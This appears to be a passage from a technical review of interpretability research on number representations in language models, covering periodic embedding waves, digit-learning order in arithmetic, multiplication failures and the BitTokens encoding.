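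Number embeddings in trained language models have pronounced waves of period 2, 5 and 10, which a smooth exponential dependence on distance doesn't predict. The general theory can accommodate them because it allows any dependence on distance. If numbers ten apart appeared together more often than numbers nine apart, the embeddings would contain a wave of period 10. Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and places, but didn't test this explanation.

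They also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together and retrained the embeddings. The circle of months still appeared in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, each of which gives some information about where a month belongs. The text therefore contains redundant information about the order of the months, and a model can learn a month's position reliably from it without storing that position more than once.

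### Peaks everywhere, remainders only sometimes

Fu and colleagues separated the effects of text statistics from those of the model. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Far fewer of these models had linearly readable remainders.

To find out which features of the text matter, they trained the same transformer with 300 million parameters on altered versions of its training data. Peaks appeared every time, but a linear probe's score for the last digit varied widely (0 is chance and 100 is perfect):

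| Training data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies preserved | near 0 |

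The last row shows that the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the peaks. But frequency can't distinguish all ten last digits, because it is a single quantity and equally common digits have the same value. The other rows show that the model learns to use the words around a number and other nearby numbers to tell the digits apart, and that no single source accounts for the whole effect.

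The score also depended on the architecture. With the Muon optimiser, the transformer scored 85.4, while two newer kinds of recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 77.8 and 76.7. An LSTM stayed near chance with either 4 or 12 layers. When Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as in a transformer, it scored 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for the last digit. Switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score to 72.1 but raised Mamba-2's to 80.1.

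These differences are hard to explain by the training text, since all the models trained on the same text with the same objective. They support a weaker version of the training claim, in which the text makes separable remainders useful or easy to learn, but the architecture and optimiser determine how well a model learns them. The peaks and the probe's accuracy grew together gradually during training, without the sudden jump typical of grokking.

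Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these transformers further on additions of six and nine digits, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained with random numbers. However, the random numbers would also have prevented the second model from learning anything else about how numbers are used, so the benefit may not come from the remainders alone.

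### When addition produces remainders

Training on addition alone can produce separable remainders as well, but this depends on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. The probes were nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. Each token of the answer satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

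so the model has to solve addition modulo 1,000, and 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10.

When every operand and sum was below 1,000, and therefore a single token, probes for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 stayed near chance, though one of two runs with AdamW still learned to solve new sums. Because no sum reached 1,000, the data fit addition modulo 1,000 or 1,111 as well as ordinary addition. The frequencies the model learned varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. A model can therefore learn to add correctly without representing these remainders in a linearly readable form, even when the task requires exact answers.

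Another comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Models learned the usual remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

### Extra remainders in some larger models

Fu and colleagues also probed the number embeddings of eight pretrained models. The last digit was readable in all of them, but other remainders were not (scores slightly below zero are no better than chance):

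| Model | Parameters | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Modulo 9 | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 7 billion | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
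| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The three digits of a number below 1,000 already identify it, so its remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 are redundant. Yet the remainder modulo 3 is easier to read from the larger Llama models than from the smaller ones, and DeepSeek-V3 also has readable remainders modulo 7 and 9. This is the most direct sign so far that larger models hold more periodic encodings.

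This evidence is still limited. Mamba outscored the much larger Falcon-Mamba on the remainder after division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3 differs from the others in its training data and design as well as its size. Nobody has shown that the models use these remainders. A linear probe can read a weak wave if little else varies in the same direction, so the evidence need not conflict with Štefánik and colleagues' finding that eight models shared the same leading frequencies.

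Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers at the last token for numbers of up to six digits. The probe scored 98.1 for the remainder modulo 1,000 in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Small models can therefore encode the last three digits precisely even when they are poor at arithmetic.

### Large digits first

The order in which a model learns the parts of an answer also offers evidence of what training rewards. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000, with one token per digit. The models learned the thousands digit of the sum first, then the hundreds, tens and units. They learned in this order even when they had to write the answer in reverse, starting with the units as people do in long addition. The reversed format also slowed learning overall.

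Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps predict another. A large hundreds digit in one operand makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the model can learn something from each operand separately. The units digit of one operand alone doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum, because the other three operands make every last digit equally likely. It becomes informative when combined with the carry from the units column. If that carry is zero, the units digits add up to 9 or less, so a 7 in one operand means that the sum ends in 7, 8 or 9.

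They tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random labels might have disrupted training, so they also kept the correct answers and removed the thousands digit from the loss. The error rates on the other three digits again stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

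In this setting, the model learns a sum's rough size first, and its ability to get the last digit exactly right depends on that. This is surprising because the last digit of a sum doesn't depend on the higher digits of the numbers being added. The result may not carry over to text, where numbers aren't uniformly distributed and many sums are short. In 3 + 4, for example, the units digit is also the leading digit, so a model can learn it directly.

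Partly learned skills can also interfere with one another. Models trained to compare two four-digit numbers first learned to compare the thousands digits, then temporarily got worse at this while learning when to answer that the numbers were equal. Models trained to sort numbers sometimes swapped digits between them, as if 4661 and 6252 had become 4662 and 6251.

The models learned the digits in a different order for multiplication by a single digit. They learned the units digit early while also working down from the leading digit, and they learned the middle digits last.

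### An exact solution that training misses

With larger multiplications, a transformer may never learn the middle digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, units first. It got fewer than 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, then the third-lowest, but not the four in between. A model with 12 layers failed in the same way.

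The same small architecture can represent an exact solution. Bai and colleagues trained another copy with written intermediate steps, which they removed a few tokens at a time until the model had to answer directly. With this method, called implicit chain of thought, the model reached 100% accuracy.

The difficulty is that a middle digit depends on many products of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero. For digit k of the answer, the model has to form

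ĉ(k) = Σ over i + j = k of a(i)b(j) + carry from digit k − 1

The answer digit is the last digit of ĉ(k), and its remaining digits form the next carry. For 8331 × 5015, the sum for k = 3 is 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48. Adding a carry of 1 gives ĉ(3) = 49, so the model writes 9 and carries 4.

In the successful model, attention heads in the first layer collected pairs of digits at earlier positions, and heads in the second layer retrieved the pairs needed for each answer digit. A linear probe recovered ĉ(k) much more accurately from the successful model than from the unsuccessful one.

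Bai and colleagues then added a second objective to ordinary training. It penalized the squared error in predicting ĉ(k) from two attention heads with a linear readout. The model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. They acknowledge that the remedy works only for this task, but it shows that the original objective led the network to a poor solution even though a better one existed. Training may therefore fail to find an encoding even if that encoding would lower the loss. This weakens the argument from margins, which assumes that training accumulates whatever widens the margin.

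The successful model also encoded digits with waves of period 2, 5 and 10, while the unsuccessful one had no obvious pattern. In the successful model's final layer, the ten digits formed two parallel pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. Six wave terms, including a constant, explained a median of 99% of the variation in that layer and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because six terms would explain more than half the variation in ten random values. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit using all the remaining frequencies as well, but ten terms can fit any ten values.

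So periodic encodings may develop together with a calculation that uses them, rather than arising first and making it possible. The experiment doesn't settle which comes first.

Larger models may still be able to learn the task. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their diagnosis, arguing that the distant dependencies come from writing numbers as a one-dimensional sequence. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters suffices. On both accounts, a small model can represent an exact solution, but ordinary training on a sequence of digits can fail to find it.

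### Encodings made exact by design

Researchers can also give a model an exact number encoding instead of waiting for it to learn one. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, first measured how well large models calculate with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5, from 2025, gave the exact product in 14.2% of cases with minimal reasoning and in 97.8% with maximal reasoning, which took an average of 8,749 tokens. (They could not rule out that the model used hidden tools.)

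The errors with minimal reasoning were far from random. A score based on relative error, which roughly measures the share of digits that are right before the first mistake, averaged 0.309. With exact answers excluded, the score corresponds to about three correct leading digits out of 15. So without written steps, the model had a good rough value for products it could not work out exactly.

Kreitner and colleagues then designed BitTokens, which represent any number as a single token. The encoding uses the standard 64-bit format in which computers store decimal numbers:

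v = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent E and 52 hold the fraction. The exponent gives the number's rough size on a logarithmic scale, and the fraction refines it. Each bit has its own dimension, with a value of −1 or 1, and the model predicts each bit of the answer separately.

They compared this with other encodings in a model with 117 million parameters that learned arithmetic, comparison tasks and ordinary text together. xVal multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, so it is purely a magnitude encoding. FoNE, which Zhou, Fu and colleagues designed after finding waves in pretrained models, places each number on circles whose periods are powers of ten. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

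| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single-digit tokens | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

xVal's poor result is expected from a single magnitude with limited resolution. FoNE's poor result is more informative because its encoding is precise. The network can add angles separately on each circle, but multiplication has no such rule. Kreitner and colleagues argue that each circle of the product depends on many circles of both operands, so the network has to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again. The last digit of a product of whole numbers is an exception. A precise encoding can therefore suit addition but hinder multiplication.

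With BitTokens, a small network can calculate accurately in a single step, so the errors of ordinary models don't prove that they are too small. But this accuracy also depended on training the models on 30 million examples of each task, in order of increasing difficulty. Without that ordering, the multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385 (GPT-5 scored 0.309 on the same measure). Single-digit tokens scored higher under the same conditions, at 0.484. Ordinary training on text lacks both the exact encoding and the ordered examples, and without the ordering, the encoding helps little with multiplication.

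Another ablation shows that redundancy can make a calculation easier, a benefit unrelated to noise. BitTokens include the bits of 1/n alongside those of n. The reciprocal adds no information, because n determines it, but removing it lowered the score for division from 0.995 to 0.351. With the reciprocal available, the network can divide by multiplying. A language model might likewise benefit from a redundant encoding, such as a separate signal for odd and even numbers, because it saves a step in some calculation.

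BitTokens, which encodes each number as a single token, did worse than single-digit tokens at averaging a list of numbers, scoring 0.534 compared with 0.965 when each model was trained on one task alone. A model that writes one digit at a time can keep calculating between digits, but a model that writes the whole number at once has to finish the calculation beforehand.
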